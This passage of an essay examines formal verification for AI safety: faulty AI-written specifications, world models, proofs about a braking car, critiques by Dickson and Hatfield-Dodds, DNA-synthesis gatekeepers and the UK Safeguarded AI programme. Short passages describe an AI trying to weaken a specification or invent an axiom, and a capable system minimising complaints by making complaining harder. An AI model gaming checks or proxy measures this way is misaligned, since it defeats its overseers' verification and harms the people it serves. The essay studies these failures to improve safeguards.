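AI systems make similar mistakes when they write the specification themselves. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a short Java program that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a specification with two conditions:

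- The input lies between "A" and "z" in the computer's ordering of characters.
- If the input is a lowercase letter, the output is a capital letter.

A verifier confirmed that the program meets this specification, but a program that always returned "Q" would meet it too. The specification also excludes valid inputs such as "+", so the proof doesn't cover them.

A specification can also be right in the case that people check first and wrong in others. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved correct. One routine, part of the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct for the scheme's smallest size but not for its larger ones. Every proof succeeded, and the smallest size passed its tests. The error appeared only when the agents' code for the larger sizes failed to reproduce known correct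 outputs.

If a model sees a faulty program while writing the specification, it may copy the fault. Given a program that should return the larger of two numbers but returns the smaller, it might write that the result must be no larger than either, and the proof would succeed even though the program is wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested three models on incorrect programs. Verification usually failed, as it should. But when a specification accepted an incorrect program, the model had more often been misled by the program than written a specification that was merely too weak. GPT-5.5 had been misled in about 82% of these cases.

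One remedy is to test the specification. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) does this by giving the verifier examples of wrong answers and, if the specification allows one, sending the error back to the model. This exposed several specifications by Claude Opus 4.5 that were too weak, even though the code had passed verification. The method has the usual limitation of testing, since a specification can rule out every wrong answer on the list and still allow others.

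### A car that has to stop

Now consider a physical rule: the vehicle stops before it reaches an obstacle. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and starts braking half a second after it detects something ahead. Its stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, t is the delay, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), and μ measures the friction between the tyres and the road. On a dry road with μ = 0.7, the car needs about 39 metres. Someone could therefore prove that it always stops in time if it detects every obstacle at least 40 metres away.

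On a wet road with μ = 0.35, the stopping distance is about 68 metres, and the car would hit an obstacle 40 metres away at roughly 50 km/h. The proof is correct, but it assumed a dry road.

A more useful proof would need a model of much more than friction:

- how far away the sensors detect an obstacle at night or in fog, and how often they miss one
- the slope of the road and the condition of the brakes and tyres
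- what pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers might do
- which objects count as obstacles, since a car should stop for a child but perhaps not for a plastic bag

People are the hardest part to model. At 72 km/h, no controller can stop in time for someone who steps out 15 metres ahead, so nothing can satisfy the rule as written. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable. They suggest describing a set of things a person might do and proving that the system is safe for all of them.

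This avoids predicting what people will do, but it can make the system much less useful. If someone might step out 5 metres ahead at any moment, the car in the example would have to stay below about 20 km/h even on a dry road. If the specification ignores people who step out without warning, the car can go faster, but the proof no longer covers an accident that people very much want to prevent. There is no mathematical way to decide which specification is better.

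### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call their general approach guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts. The world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, the specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier provides evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. With W for the world model and S for the specification, a proof establishes that

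if W is correct, then the system's effects satisfy S

The proof does not establish that W is correct or that S is what people want. Even a perfect verifier would have accepted the car's proof, which did not hold on a wet road because W was wrong, and the empty list, which passed because S was wrong.

The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include its own uncertainty. In a simple case, W has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step. A system that is proved safe for n steps is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

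(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. One way to keep the number of steps small is to run the system for a limited time and then verify it again. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend comparing the world model's predictions with what happens, and switching to a simpler backup system if they disagree. These precautions are sensible, but ε is an estimate, and an adversary would look for situations in which the model is wrong.

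*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades world models by how much safety each kind would provide. Near the bottom is a trained simulator that nobody understands. Higher up are models that experts have fully checked, and then models proved to follow from the laws of physics. The top grade has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The corrected specification for sorting is of this kind, since whether a list is in order doesn't depend on the state of the world, but most of the harms that people worry about do.

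### Where the definition of harm breaks down

Suppose the requirement is that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next. Advice to take aspirin may help one person and endanger another who has a bleeding disorder. A proof that the chatbot meets the requirement would need a world model with that level of detail for every user and every subject.

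Even with such a model, people would disagree about what counts as harm. A surgeon, for example, injures a patient in order to cure them. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of the UK research programme she directs, mentions specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Such a specification would allow the operation, because the patient would have been worse off without it. But it would also allow a system to see a fire and give no warning, because the outcome is no worse than if the system had done nothing.

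Developers might instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this requires a reliable way to find out what an AI system believes. The proof would then depend on the kind of interpretability result that provable-safety advocates consider too weak.

A third possibility is to replace harm with something measurable, such as the number of complaints. This may work well until a capable system tries to minimise that number, which it could do by making it harder to complain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A specification therefore has to be much more accurate for a system that is good at planning than for one that is not.

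Researchers could also train a neural network on human judgements and use it as the definition of harm. A proof might then show that a system never does anything the network labels harmful, but nobody would have certified the network itself. More data might not fix this. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most sources of data fit several different sets of human preferences, however much they provide.

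Advocates of formal specification reply that most other approaches to AI safety also have to formalise what people want. This is true of any method that trains a system towards a target. But a person testing a system can object to an output without having written down a rule in advance, whereas a proof covers only the objections that someone thought of beforehand.

### Dickson's objections and the charge that the problem has only moved

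In 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that formal verification would not provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. He made five objections:

1. Proofs are about symbols, and any description of the physical world in symbols is approximate.
2. The most serious threats involve human bodies, minds and societies, which are too complex to model precisely.
3. Even a perfect model needs data about the starting conditions, and nobody can collect enough of it.
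4. AI will not solve these modelling problems until it is so advanced that the help comes too late.
5. A proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine in front of you is the one in the proof.

One of Dickson's examples is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to look for faults in its software, but they did not prove that the spacecraft would land. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

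Some of his criticism is aimed at guarantees that a system will never fail, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues would accept a limit on the probability of failure. But they also want guarantees that hold against adversaries, and such a limit would not hold if it were calculated from a poor model. AI's rapid progress in writing proofs since 2024 doesn't refute his fourth objection, because he expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would help enough with modelling and specification.

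In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about the whole framework. He distinguishes the properties people care about, the specification, the program and reality, and sees a substantial gap between each of these and the next. Someone who offers a proof based on a world model has "just moved" the problem, because they must now convince others that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time listing the threats and explaining why each one would or would not be a problem.

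Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down so others can challenge them. This is a good answer when the assumptions are few enough to check, but it is much less helpful when they include a theory of human behaviour.

They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate models of the world are possible. This doesn't support their conclusion as strongly as they need, because an attacker can choose one plan and learn only the part of the world that matters for it, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might try.

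### The dispute over DNA synthesisers

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should run only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proof that the DNA is safe for people, which he said would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argued that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a human body for years. The leading simulation he could find, from 2022, modelled a single very simple cell for 20 minutes.

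Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had something much simpler in mind. A government body or a safety committee would decide which sequences were acceptable and sign them digitally. The machine would only make sequences with a valid signature, and it would erase its cryptographic keys if someone tampered with it. The proof would cover the signature check and the hardware, so it would not involve biology.

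This is a far more realistic goal, and it shows how much can depend on the choice of specification. But it guarantees only that the machine makes nothing unapproved. People still have to judge what is safe to approve, the sensors have to detect tampering, and the rule doesn't cover machines built without the check.

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves propose the more ambitious version, however. Among the easier goals, they list machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, but they also describe an AI system that could verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson's objection applies fully to that proposal.

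### Designing for proof and using coarse rules

Omohundro's general reply to Dickson was that engineers don't have to prove things about arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. If they can't predict how long a search will take, for example, they can add a time limit and a safe response for when it runs out. It is then easy to prove that the search will stop within the limit.

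He compared this with bridges. Engineers follow design rules based on tested models of materials and forces, and their bridges rarely fall down. A proof checker could confirm that a bridge designed by AI follows the same rules. The history of bridges partly supports him. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theoretical understanding later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

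Another participant objected that the rules work because the engineers who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could probably make it collapse while following every rule. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would not withstand powerful AI adversaries. He wants formal models that cover every attack available to a specified class of adversaries. Building such models is much harder than encoding existing rules.

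Designing for proof works best for things people build from scratch, such as software, chips and locks. Nobody can redesign pedestrians or the human immune system to make them easier to verify. Omohundro argued that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everyday life, but knowing those laws doesn't mean anyone can calculate their consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even with a perfect model of physics, nobody could determine whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

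Omohundro also argued that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes. For software, his examples include never reading memory outside the permitted area, never revealing private information and never running forever. Developers can reuse such rules for many programs. He also gave the rule that robots and cars should not crash into things or harm people. This rule is just as simple to state in English, but writing it as a formal specification raises all the problems of the stopping car.

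Other coarse rules avoid these problems because they limit a machine without reference to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI hardware that works only in an agreed location, stops after a fixed time or has a remote off switch. Such limits are comparatively easy to specify. They could restrict how long a dangerous system operates, but they don't make it safe while it is running.

### How well has verified software held up?

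Omohundro wanted to begin with computer security, where people can often state exactly what they want. The aim is to protect computers and infrastructure from attacks by AI without first proving anything about the AI. This part of the plan has already produced results.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that verified an existing cryptographic library in 11.4 hours for $466.99 in model fees. People had supplied the main specifications and a set of trusted facts. The system also rejected attempts by the AI to weaken a specification or invent an axiom. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports a bug that researchers found while proving code correct. When a program requested random-looking data in several pieces, some of the bytes could be wrong. Another team found the same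 bug by comparing the code's outputs with those of a different implementation.

Proof does not always reveal new bugs. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) found no unknown memory vulnerabilities, which it attributes partly to good earlier testing. It did find missing safety annotations and incorrect documentation. The main benefit was a guarantee for each verified function.

Verified systems can still fail. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent on several servers. They found 16 bugs:

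| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It did not guarantee that a repeated request would be carried out only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A client could slip extra commands into a request |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None found in more than eight months |

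The last row is strong evidence that proof works, because mature systems without proofs often have bugs in their protocols. The other rows show that an error in a few hundred lines of surrounding code can still crash a verified server or corrupt its data. Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing tool focused on the boundary between verified and unverified code, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

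AI-written software has shown a similar pattern. According to kirancodes.me, 105 million test runs of the verified compression program lean-zip found no memory errors in the program's own code. Besides the bug in Lean's runtime, the tests found a way to make the program stop working, which no specification had ruled out. The program's main theorem, which Lean (2026) states with a size limit, covers only data that the program itself has compressed, not a file that an attacker has written by hand.

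Rechecking the proof might not reveal such a gap. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) reports an audit of an AI agent's proofs about the memory safety of a cryptographic library. All six proof files passed when rechecked, but the specification did not match the real library in one error case, and the proofs relied on an unproved step in an older module.

The proof checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean show a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

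The verified operating system kernel seL4 is the best-documented example of the assumptions that remain after a proof. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them. The hardware must work as described, and nobody may tamper with it. About 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of startup code must be correct. Devices with direct access to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets do not leak does not cover timing channels, in which an attacker learns a secret from how long an operation takes.

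The kernel's developers write that even a mathematical proof gives no absolute guarantee about the physical world, and they warn that users may expect something that seL4 has not been proved to do. Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem has moved here, but it has also become much smaller, because people can concentrate on a short list instead of reviewing the whole kernel. According to Ammann, the kernel was among the verified components that withstood sustained attacks by testers in an American defence programme, including attacks on a helicopter with people on board.

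These results support starting with security, but they do not show that the method will extend to harm in general. Proving that nobody can break into a program is different from proving that the program will never damage anything else, which would require a description of everything it might affect. A perfectly secure payment system will still send money to a fraudster if an AI persuades the account holder to approve the transfer.

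### What the Safeguarded AI programme has changed

The UK's Safeguarded AI programme set out to test the approach in the physical world. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the programme's funding as £59 million. The original thesis, from early 2024, was that AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

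When the programme dropped its plans for specialised AI in November 2025, Dalrymple told ARIA that he expected general models to have many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for specialised AI to its mathematical tools.

ARIA then also changed the applications, dropping a planned second round of projects on physical systems and making cybersecurity the main focus. First-round projects continued. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the supply process, and identified where AI with guarantees might be most useful. It is still building and testing these systems with companies.

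In 2026, ARIA invited proposals from teams that would verify security-critical software and from teams that would try to break it. Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall as a first demonstration. It would protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control that now communicate over the internet.

The programme therefore moved towards the goals that Omohundro recommended starting with. ARIA's stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of better security, and Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. So the change isn't proof that Dickson was right about physical systems, but by the time the programme ends in late 2027, it will have provided less evidence about whether guarantees can work outside software.

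Ammann still lists energy grids, medical devices and transport as later applications. She expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over more of the proving. The programme is therefore also funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and cases that a specification handles badly, and research on how the people affected could have a say in which risks are acceptable.
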